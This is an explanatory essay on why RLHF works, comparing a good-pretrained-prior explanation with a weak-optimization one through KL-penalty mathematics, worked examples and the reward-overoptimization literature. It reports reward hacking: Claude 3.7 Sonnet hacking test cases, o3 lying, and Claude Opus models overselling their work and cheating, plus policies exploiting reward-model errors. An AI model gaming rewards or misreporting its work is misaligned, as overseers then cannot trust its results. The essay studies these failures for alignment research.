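# Telling a good pretrained prior from weak optimization as explanations of RLHF's success

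## Two explanations of why RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI established the standard recipe with InstructGPT in 2022, and the method became widely known through ChatGPT.

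RLHF has produced better-behaved models than one would expect from early writing on AI alignment. One explanation, prior-anchoring, is that the trained model stays close to a pretrained model that already behaves acceptably. Another, weak optimization, is that training has not yet pushed hard enough on a flawed measure of quality to exploit its errors. If prior-anchoring is right, developers should care most about what a model learns before RLHF. If weak optimization is right, models may behave worse under heavier training.

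### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

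Several stages of training lie between those two answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model on example responses, still by next-token prediction, until it reliably answers like an assistant. They then show annotators two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model gives any response a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other. This score is called the proxy reward because it substitutes for the true reward, the actual quality of the response, which nobody can measure directly at the scale training needs.

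Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training is now the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model that this stage started from. The distance is measured by KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy is than the reference to give each response. If the policy is ten times as likely to give a response, the logarithm is about 2.3 nats. The KL coefficient β converts nats into units of reward, so at β = 0.05 the penalty for that response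 is about 0.12. The penalty is largest for responses that the reference model would almost never give.

Without the second term, the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives the single highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even with a perfect reward. In practice, unrestrained optimization tends to produce nonsense, repeated text or sudden switches of language. However, Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of his course that many recent recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

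### Why anyone expected trouble

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good once people make it a target, and reward models are imperfect measures to begin with. Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another on only 68 and 72 percent of comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity and sycophancy among the faults RLHF can amplify.

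*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small worked example of how this goes wrong. A prompt has three possible responses. The starting model gives the first two 49 percent of the time each and the third 2 percent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 60 percent true acceptability and 40 percent a spurious feature, and the third response has so much of that feature that it scores highest. The reward would still look accurate on ordinary samples, because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third rarely appears.

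Suppose the spurious feature scores 1 for the third response and 0 for the others, and that training finds the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. Each response's probability is then proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). Average acceptability before training is 0.74. With β at 0.1 it rises to 0.82, mostly because probability moves from the second response to the first. With β at 0.02 the third response has 86 percent of the probability, and average acceptability drops to 0.47. This drop is an example of overoptimization, in which optimizing further raises proxy reward but lowers true reward.

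Alignment writers expected the same failure on a larger scale. In one well-known thought experiment, a man asks a device that can bring about any outcome to get his mother out of a burning building, and the device gets her out by blowing up the building. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* cites this story and notes that such failures were very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s but are pretty uncommon in language models. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. It is puzzling that developers have optimized a flawed proxy in some of the most widely used software in the world and have mostly got useful assistants.

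The qualifier "for the most part" matters. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the first models with heavy reinforcement learning were worrying because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often hacked test cases and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Anthropic's later models did better in automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke misbehavior and another model grades the result, even as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the weak-optimization explanation, since Anthropic was also adding training data and prompts aimed at the bad behavior, so the reward was changing as optimization pressure increased.

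Ryan Greenblatt gives a less flattering account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work and skipped the harder parts of large tasks, and that they cheated fairly often on very difficult ones. He mainly attributes this to poor incentives in reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. He acknowledges that he uses the models for harder tasks than most people do, and a proxy reward is likely to be least accurate on such tasks. Much of the training behind both accounts goes beyond RLHF in the narrow sense, so neither shows clearly how well RLHF itself works.

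### A good prior

The prior-anchoring explanation draws on Bayesian inference, which revises a prior distribution in light of evidence to get a posterior. Korbak and colleagues propose treating the reference model as the prior, the reward as evidence about which responses people want, and the policy that best satisfies the penalized objective as the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. The target of training is then the reference model's whole range of responses, reweighted toward those that score well, rather than the single best-scoring response.

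They also conclude that RLHF's success seems to come from the KL penalty rather than from maximizing reward. Reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to degenerate text, and Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a divergence from a similar target distribution but is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

The success they have in mind is mostly fluent and varied text. They treat collapse onto one response as a separate problem from a wrong reward, and they concede that a language model can exploit the errors of any reward model. The Bayesian reading also doesn't imply that the prior is good, since staying close to a badly behaved model would preserve its bad behavior.

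Korbak tentatively suggested the missing premise in a discussion of the argument with other researchers. Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, had said that staying close to the original distribution felt to him like a hack, and that it would be better to capture what one cares about and optimize that. Korbak replied that web text might already be approximately aligned with human preferences, so training would need to change the distribution only a little. The reward model would then have to be right only about text similar to what people write, not about every conceivable text. This conjecture overlooks that the usual reference model has been through SFT, so it reflects handpicked example answers as well as web text.

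A reply to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the KL penalty works mainly at the level of sentences, so it prevents gibberish but barely constrains plans. A model could then write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. A simple calculation gives this some support. Suppose the reference model cheats in 1 percent of its responses. A policy that always cheats, and otherwise writes exactly as the reference model does when it cheats, has a KL divergence from it of only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is small for a response hundreds of tokens long. The penalty's protection therefore depends a good deal on how rare the bad behavior was to start with, and is strongest when the reference model almost never shows it.

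### Weak pressure

The weak-optimization explanation can start from another remark in the same discussion, by Jacob Hilton, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. He expected that as long as training changes the policy only a small amount, any method that does a reasonable job of raising reward and controlling that change can work in practice. His example was PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in the classic recipe, which already limits how fast the policy moves, so with good tuning one can remove the KL penalty from the reward entirely. Christiano agreed that a wide range of options seemed fine for now. He valued the penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

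Hilton was talking about algorithms. To explain good behavior, we also have to suppose that the reward model's worst errors lie among responses the starting model rarely gives, and that light training seldom reaches them. The reward then only has to be roughly right about the responses that come up, and the base model needn't be especially good.

There is evidence that such errors exist. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. A policy trained against one reward model kept scoring higher on that model, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains stopped carrying over to the other model.

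How light RLHF training has been is harder to determine. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. This is at best a rough guide to RLHF, because R1 is best known for training on answers that a program can check. Lambert expects reinforcement learning's share of compute to keep growing. That share may overstate how much reinforcement learning contributes. Steven Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that a model learns something from every token it imitates, but needs orders of magnitude more tokens to learn anything new through reinforcement learning.

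Korbak replied to Hilton that early stopping and PPO's limits are implicit KL penalties, and so still amount to updating a prior. That seems fair as far as it goes. Nobody in the exchange disputed that the policy had stayed near its starting point. The open question is whether policies near that point behave well because pretraining made them good, or because the reward's serious errors happen to lie farther away.

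### What each explanation predicts

Suppose developers train a base model much harder against the same flawed reward. The weak-optimization explanation predicts that the proxy reward will keep rising while true quality peaks and then falls, even with a good base model. The prior-anchoring explanation predicts that behavior should stay acceptable if the policy remains near the reference model, but it makes no prediction if the training moves the policy far away.

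Some people hold a stronger version of the good-prior explanation. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one reader doubted that more reinforcement learning would be enough to escape "the huge size of the goodness target in the prior", given developers' other safeguards. If good behavior makes up that much of what a pretrained model readily does, even heavy training should mostly produce good behavior. This version directly contradicts the weak-optimization explanation.

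If the same training starts from a worse base model, one that picked up more bad behavior in pretraining, prior-anchoring predicts a worse assistant, because the penalty keeps the policy close to that model. Under weak optimization, the base model is not an anchor, so the same training should move the better and worse models toward the same good behavior and narrow the gap between them, provided the reward ranks the common responses correctly. But training too light to exploit a reward may also be too light to repair a bad model, so a gap that remains after light training is weak evidence for anchoring. The evidence would be much stronger if the gap remained after training that changed both models a great deal.

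The three-response example shows how easily both explanations can be partly true. When the bad response started at 2 percent, mild optimization raised average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.82. If it starts at 20 percent instead, and the other two at 40 percent each, the same optimization lowers average acceptability from 0.68 to 0.61, with the reward and β unchanged. The prior therefore matters, but even the better prior did not prevent a bad result under hard optimization.

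Hubinger holds a mixed view of this sort about real models. He thinks relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning bring out a persona that the base model already contains, and in late 2025 he judged that developers were still largely using such amounts. By then he put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone at only 1 to 5 percent. He worried most about much larger amounts of reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which he expects to create agents with long-term goals instead of a persona from the base model. Lambert, who is writing more about engineering than safety, makes a similar distinction. He has long described post-training as bringing out what is already in the base model, and he now expects that description to remain correct only for lighter post-training recipes.

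## Why changing the KL coefficient cannot separate the two explanations

In a KL sweep, researchers train the same model several times against the same reward, with a different KL coefficient β each time. This cannot separate the two explanations because, with the reference model and the reward fixed, lowering β always lets the model stray further from the reference model and also optimizes the reward harder. Suppose the model behaves well when β is large and worse as β shrinks. It is then correct to say both that the runs with small β strayed from a good model, as a believer in prior-anchoring will conclude, and that they pushed harder on a flawed reward, as a believer in weak optimization will conclude.

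### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. The penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

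The quantity in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives roughly this proof. The result is much older than RLHF. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that people fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

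The formula is easiest to interpret as a comparison between two responses. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes it in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier one response is than another:

log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

The prior term and the reward term add. If a bad response scores higher than a good one but still hardly ever appears, the prior term must be very negative, the reward term must be small, or both must be true to some degree. Prior-anchoring emphasizes the prior term, and weak optimization the reward term.

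*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that an extremely large KL penalty leaves the reference model unchanged, while a penalty approaching zero gives plain reward maximization among the responses that the reference model can produce. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero would therefore stay at zero however small β became. But language models give some tiny probability to practically any string, so this rarely rules out a response.

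### Reward and distance rise together

It helps to write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means more pressure. Z is then the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(λr(y)). Differentiating log Z once with respect to λ gives the average reward under the best policy, and differentiating it again gives the variance of that reward. Hence

dE[r]/dλ = Var(r)

For the distance, putting π* into the definition of KL divergence gives KL = λ · E[r] − log Z. Its derivative is E[r] + λ · Var(r) − E[r], so

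dKL/dλ = λ · Var(r)

Gaikwad's *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper on the limits of RLHF, contains both identities. Because a variance can't be negative, more pressure raises proxy reward and distance together until every response the policy still gives has the same score. Dividing one derivative by the other shows that distance grows by λ nats per unit of reward.

Fully trained policies with different values of β therefore lie on a single curve. Dymetman also proves that each policy on the curve is the closest to the reference model among all policies with the same average reward. Policies farther from the reference model could achieve the same average reward, but changing β alone never produces them.

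The KL coefficient β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Only r/β enters the formula, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. In the usual reward model, a gap of 1 between two scores means that annotators prefer the better response about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. If one team's annotators agree with each other more than another team's do, its reward model will learn larger gaps, and the same β will produce stronger optimization. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes nothing, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) points out.

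Pressure also multiplies the effect of errors in the reward. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is about robot control, but one of its lemmas applies to any policy of this form. If the proxy reward is never wrong by more than ε, the policy that is best for the proxy lies within 2λε nats of the policy that would be best for the true reward, starting from the same reference. The probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses differ by at most ½(exp(2λε) − 1), which is 11 percentage points at λε = 0.1. The bound holds for any reference model, so gentle pressure on a fairly accurate reward does little harm of its own, which gives some support to the weak-optimization explanation.

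### A worked example

Consider a prompt with three possible responses. The first is helpful, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. The second is plain and harmless, with 0 for both. The third exploits the reward model, with a proxy reward of 2 but a true value of −5. Reference model A gives these responses with probabilities of 0.30, 0.699 and 0.001.

At λ = 5, which is β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the helpful response's probability by exp(5), or about 148, and the exploit's by exp(10), or about 22,026. The three weights become 44.5, 0.7 and 22.0. Dividing by their sum gives the exploit 33 percent. The same calculation at other values of λ gives this sweep:

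| λ | Helpful | Exploit | KL from A (nats) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.5% | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 2.2 | 78% | 2.3% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 85% | 5.7% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 66% | 33% | 2.38 | 1.32 | −0.98 |

The table shows typical overoptimization. Proxy reward rises in every row, while true value peaks at about λ = 2.2 and then falls sharply.

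Prior-anchoring and weak optimization both account for every row. Under prior-anchoring, the policy behaves well at λ = 1 because it is only 0.13 nats from a model that exploits once in a thousand responses, but at λ = 5 it has moved 2.38 nats away and lost that protection. Under weak optimization, training is too light to exploit the reward's error at λ = 1 but heavy enough at λ = 5. The log-odds of the exploit against the helpful response are −5.7 + λ. At λ = 1 they are −4.7, and one can attribute that low value either to the large negative constant or to the small λ.

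A sweep in which nothing went wrong would be just as hard to interpret. If the exploit's starting probability were one in a billion, the policy would look excellent at every λ in the table. A very good prior could explain that result, but so could weak pressure, because the exploit would overtake the helpful response at about λ = 19.5.

The good-prior explanation implies that the same training from a worse prior would have produced bad behavior, while the weak-optimization explanation implies that harder training from the same prior would have. A sweep over KL coefficients can't test the first claim because every run starts from the same prior. It does include harder training, but bad behavior far from the reference model isn't evidence against the good-prior explanation, which attributes good behavior to staying close to that model.

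### What counts as the same optimization

The natural remedy is to change the prior and keep the optimization the same. Suppose reference model B is identical to A except that it assigns the exploit a probability of 0.00001, a hundredth of A's, and adds the difference to the plain response. Whether a policy trained from B is safer than one trained from A depends on what "the same optimization" means.

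| Reference | Held equal to A's run | λ | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Exploit | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 2.38 | 1.32 | 33% | −0.98 |
| B | β | 5 | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.96 |
| B | KL | 8.6 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 16% | 0.06 |
| B | Proxy reward | 9.5 | 3.85 | 1.32 | 32% | −0.90 |

At equal β, the better prior, B, appears to solve the problem almost completely. But the policy trained from B has also moved less than half as far and has a lower proxy reward, so its advantage could simply reflect less optimization. At equal KL, B's advantage is only about twofold. At equal proxy reward, it nearly disappears. Only the exploit scores above 1, so any policy that averages 1.32 must exploit about a third of the time, whatever its prior.

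Developers make all of these comparisons in practice. A developer who reuses a recipe on a new base model holds β equal. Early RLHF held KL roughly equal. Lambert describes how the first project to apply the method to language models set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β, raising it when KL was above the target and lowering it when KL was below, by at most 2 percent per update. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that a fixed KL budget leads to the same formula, with λ set to use up the budget. Later recipes that kept the penalty mostly returned to a small constant β. A developer who trains until the score reaches some target holds proxy reward equal, perhaps without realizing it.

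The choice of coefficient can greatly affect performance. Dong and colleagues argue that no single fixed coefficient can both exploit an accurate reward estimate and protect against an inaccurate one. Their method adjusts the coefficient during training to keep the distance within a set limit. It succeeded 68 percent of the time across 50 simulated control tasks, compared with 46 percent for the best alternative they tested.

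Policies with equal KL from the reference can still differ in their exposure to the reward's errors. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken score of 1,000. A policy that gives this response 1 percent of the time can have a KL of only about 0.08 nats from the reference, yet it gains 10 units of proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularization doesn't mitigate errors of this sort, where the distribution of mistakes has a heavy tail.

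A fourth meaning is equal training steps, the natural choice for anyone with a fixed compute budget. For an idealized algorithm, equal steps would amount to equal β. If each step multiplied every response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescaled, then t steps without a penalty would give exactly the formula's policy at λ = ηt.

Real algorithms can directly reinforce only the responses they sample. In the first 10,000 samples, a run starting from A would produce the exploit about ten times, while a run starting from B would have about a 90 percent chance of never producing it. Matching the number of training steps can therefore favor the better prior even more than matching β does, at least until the run from B has sampled the exploit a few times. An experiment that compares priors should report β, KL, proxy reward and training steps together, because matching runs on only one of these can determine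 which prior appears better.

### A new reference is also a new reward

Even with all four measurements in hand, changing the reference model is not a perfectly clean intervention. Suppose an experimenter replaces reference p with reference q. From the definition of KL divergence,

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ q) = E[ r + β · log(q/p) ] − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The right-hand side keeps the old reference and adds β · log(q/p) to the reward. Both sides describe the same objective, so they have the same best policy. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this visible by expanding the objective so that β · log π_ref appears beside the reward as another term to maximize.

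In the example, moving from A to B at β = 0.2 has the same effect as keeping A and lowering the exploit's proxy reward from 2 to about 1.08, with a negligible adjustment to the plain response's reward. Either change gives an exploit rate of 0.5 percent, so a reader who saw only the final policy could not tell whether the developer had improved the prior or repaired the reward.

Almost any reference model is compatible with a given finished policy, because some reward makes up the difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* expresses that reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward of this form so that the optimal policy is exactly the distribution it wants, starting from a different reference. *Understanding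 Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that one can even write the reward without a reference model. That is a legitimate description of the policy, but it attributes everything to the reward and nothing to the prior, so it is a very poor account of how the policy came about.

An experimenter could also vary the prior gradually by mixing references, much as a sweep varies β. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that weighted KL penalties toward several references act like a single penalty toward a weighted geometric mean of those references. Penalizing distance from A and B equally would leave the exploit at 4.6 percent when λ is 5.

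The equivalence holds only at a fixed β. The added reward contains β, so the correction that imitates B at β = 0.2 is wrong at any other value. With B and the original reward, the log-odds of the exploit against the helpful response are −10.3 + λ. With A and the exploit's reward lowered to 1.08, they are −5.7 + 0.08λ. The two policies agree at λ = 5, which corresponds to β = 0.2, but at λ = 10 the exploit has 42 percent of the probability under the better prior and 0.7 percent under the better reward. A better prior lowers the exploit's log-odds by a fixed amount, which enough pressure can overcome, while a more accurate reward slows their growth as pressure rises. This is probably the most useful distinction in the example for anyone worried about much heavier training in the future.

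### Where the argument stops

A good objection to all this is that the developer has both the reference model, which gives a probability for any response, and the reward model, which gives a score. If both were fully known, one could put a worse prior into the formula, keep the reward and β, and calculate what would have happened, as in the tables above. The problem with a KL sweep is therefore missing information, since runs that share a reference aren't enough by themselves to determine what would have happened with another.

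People already do part of this calculation on real responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) took 8,192 sampled responses per prompt from a reference model, reweighted them by the exponential formula and computed the resulting KL and "gold" reward, a stand-in for true quality, without training a policy. The results followed the same pattern as best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. One could imitate a different prior by also weighting each response by how much more likely it is under that prior than under the reference model.

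The method is weakest where the two explanations disagree. A pool of 8,192 responses would contain A's exploit about eight times, but it would miss B's exploit 92 percent of the time. When it missed, the calculation would predict no exploitation at any λ, although the full formula gives 16 percent at λ = 8.6. The pool also can't represent a policy whose KL divergence from equal weights on its samples exceeds log 8,192, or about 9 nats. Computing the policy exactly is impractical too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that choosing even one token from it would require a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

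The data also don't include true value, which evaluators have to estimate. A reward model can score a million responses, but somebody has to recognize which of them are bad. If the evaluators in the example mistook the exploit for the helpful response, they would estimate the policy's true value at λ = 5 as 0.99 instead of −0.98, and their sweep would show only improvement. Both explanations are about good behavior in general, which no evaluation measures completely.

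Real training runs also stop short of the best policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any other policy falls short on the objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the best one. A small shortfall can still mean a large difference in behavior. With reference A at λ = 5, for example, a policy that lacks the exploit but otherwise matches the best policy would achieve 85 percent of the possible improvement in the objective and have a true value of 0.98. The remaining 15 percent comes entirely from learning to exploit, though a developer looking at the training curve might reasonably think the run had nearly finished.

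The path that training takes can also matter. Some recipes periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If every stage reached its optimum, one reset would double λ, just as halving β would. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that resets steered training toward policies on which the reward model was more accurate, and improved results on a summarization task. They attribute the benefit to the path of the optimization, which is not part of the formula for the final policy.

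The formula also assumes that the policy can choose any distribution for one prompt without affecting the others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that the exact match between rewards and policies requires this freedom, and that a model with a limited set of parameters can represent only some rewards. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly point out that a language model uses the same parameters to respond to many prompts, so an update has to satisfy all of them at once. They still regard the prompt-by-prompt solution as a good local description of the goal of training.

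Shared parameters also allow a model to generalize. When "prior" is used to explain generalization, it means more than it does in the formula, where it is only a list of response probabilities. Two models could have identical probabilities for every training prompt and still respond differently to a new prompt after the same training, because pretraining gave them different internal representations. If good pretraining helps mainly by making models generalize well, even careful measurements of KL on the training prompts will not detect that benefit.

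A measured sweep is still worth running because it can estimate where a particular reward stops being a useful guide for a particular model. The rate at which true value changes with λ equals the covariance between true value and proxy reward among the policy's current responses, an identity that Gaikwad also derives. In the example, this covariance is 0.20 at the start, zero at about λ = 2.2 and −1.33 at λ = 5. Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns a sweep might show: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, and steady decline. Steady decline would show that even light optimization with that reward lowers true value.

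Even this more modest use assumes that β has the same effect in practice as in the formula, which may not be true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found in its experiments that the penalty's effect on true reward was similar to that of early stopping.

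## A KL sweep that behaved like early stopping

The best-known KL sweep is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Measuring overoptimization requires a true reward to compare with the proxy, and collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. The researchers therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate those labels.

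The policies were GPT-3 models after SFT, most of them with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues trained them against the proxies with PPO and scored their responses with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This formula fitted the gold score well:

R = d(α − β_RL · log d), where d = √KL

The constant β_RL describes how quickly overoptimization sets in and is separate from the KL coefficient β, which was zero in the runs behind this curve. Under the formula, the gold score peaks at log d = α/β_RL − 1 and returns to its starting value at log d = α/β_RL. The KL is then e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak, so a policy that peaked at 10 nats would have lost all its gains by about 74 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β_RL and nearly the same α, so their policies peaked later and higher. The formula can't be right very close to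 the start, where its slope is infinite.

### What the penalty changed

The researchers fixed the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each and varied the KL penalty coefficient, β. With a large β, the KL leveled off early. But when they plotted gold score against KL, the runs all followed the same curve. A policy that the penalty held at a given KL had no higher gold score than an unpenalized policy had when it passed through the same KL during training. The penalty therefore affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier.

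At a given KL, the penalized runs scored higher on the proxy but no higher on the gold model. The higher proxy score is expected in theory, since the best policy under the penalty has the highest proxy reward available at its KL.

Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's default settings and warned that this finding "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". They did not know why PPO's built-in limit on each update, which also slows the growth of KL, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

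Both explanations of RLHF's success fit the sweep, as in the earlier worked example. Stopping early keeps the policy near a good starting model and also gives it less time to exploit the proxy.

The penalized runs had more proxy reward at the same distance from the initial model and were no worse for it. This doesn't favor prior-anchoring, because the proxy was trained on responses that the policy produced before reinforcement learning. Moving away from the initial model therefore also meant moving away from the kind of text on which the proxy was accurate, and the experiment can't separate the two.

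A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The better starting model gave better results, but it didn't make the proxy's errors any harder to exploit. This comparison covers only two sizes from one model family, so it provides little evidence about which pretraining data to use.

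### Equal distance is not equal optimization

Gao and colleagues advised against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-N, the other method they tested, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing, can increase KL without affecting either reward. Conversely, a well-aimed change that adds little KL can alter behavior a great deal. Similar algorithms may be easier to compare. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient for its own algorithm and for PPO, and found that the two reached nearly the same proxy reward at each KL.

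*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), from the first project to apply RLHF to language models, has a good example of a well-aimed change. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles. The initial model began its summary with the article's first three words 10 percent of the time, and the trained model did so 78 percent of the time. A shift of that size can take as little as 1.25 nats of KL divergence. Copying kept the summaries accurate in 29 of 30 cases, compared with 6 of 30 before training, but the researchers suspected that annotators also favored copied text because it was quick to check.

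The same project introduced the controller described earlier, which adjusts β to hold KL near a target. Without it, runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. Each update changes β by a tenth of the percentage by which KL misses the target, up to the 2 percent limit. With a target of 10 nats, a KL of 11 raises β by 1 percent. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 10 nats for cheerful writing and 6 for vivid description. Annotators judged only the style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference model supplied qualities that the reward left out, which makes this a literal case of prior-anchoring.

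Unlike a fixed β, a controller can equalize distance across runs that start from different models, but it doesn't equalize optimization. When Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL, their policies fell well short of it after 2 million samples, and longer training closed most of the gap. Two policies at the same KL can therefore have different rewards just because one trained for longer. Controllers can also work badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run in which the policy moved so far that the penalty dominated the objective, and reward began to fall midway through training.

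### When a small KL guarantees little

A KL target also assumes that a policy close to the reference can't exploit the reward much. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that this assumption can be false. They treat the proxy reward as true usefulness plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

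In the previous section's example, a response with a mistaken score of 1,000 added 10 units of proxy reward at a KL of only about 0.08 nats. With a heavy tail, the KL needed for the same gain keeps falling as scores rise. Suppose the responses scoring above some high threshold t have a total starting probability of 1/t³, and the policy raises it to 10/t. Average reward goes up by about 10 or more, but at t = 1,000,000 the KL is only 0.0003 nats. Replacing 10 with a larger number can raise proxy reward by any amount, and the KL is still negligible if t is high enough. With a light tail, such as a starting probability of exp(−t), the KL stays near 10 nats however high the threshold.

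A policy like this can be no more useful than the base model, because almost all of its responses are unchanged and the rest score highly by mistake. It is also hardly less useful, unless those rare responses are disastrous. The theorem is therefore compatible with the idea that staying close to a good model preserves good behavior, but it undermines the idea that the penalty ensures improvement. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain RLHF's success. The theorem also casts doubt on a small KL as evidence of weak optimization, since the policy could already be exploiting the reward's worst errors.

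The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They scored random strings with two open reward models, and scored ordinary responses from a Llama chat model with one of them. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only about 0.02. This loophole therefore probably doesn't matter much for reward models like those two. For others where it might matter, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) offers Rényi divergence as a remedy. It penalizes very large increases in probability more heavily than KL does, which rules out unlimited gains at a fixed budget for a class of heavy-tailed rewards.

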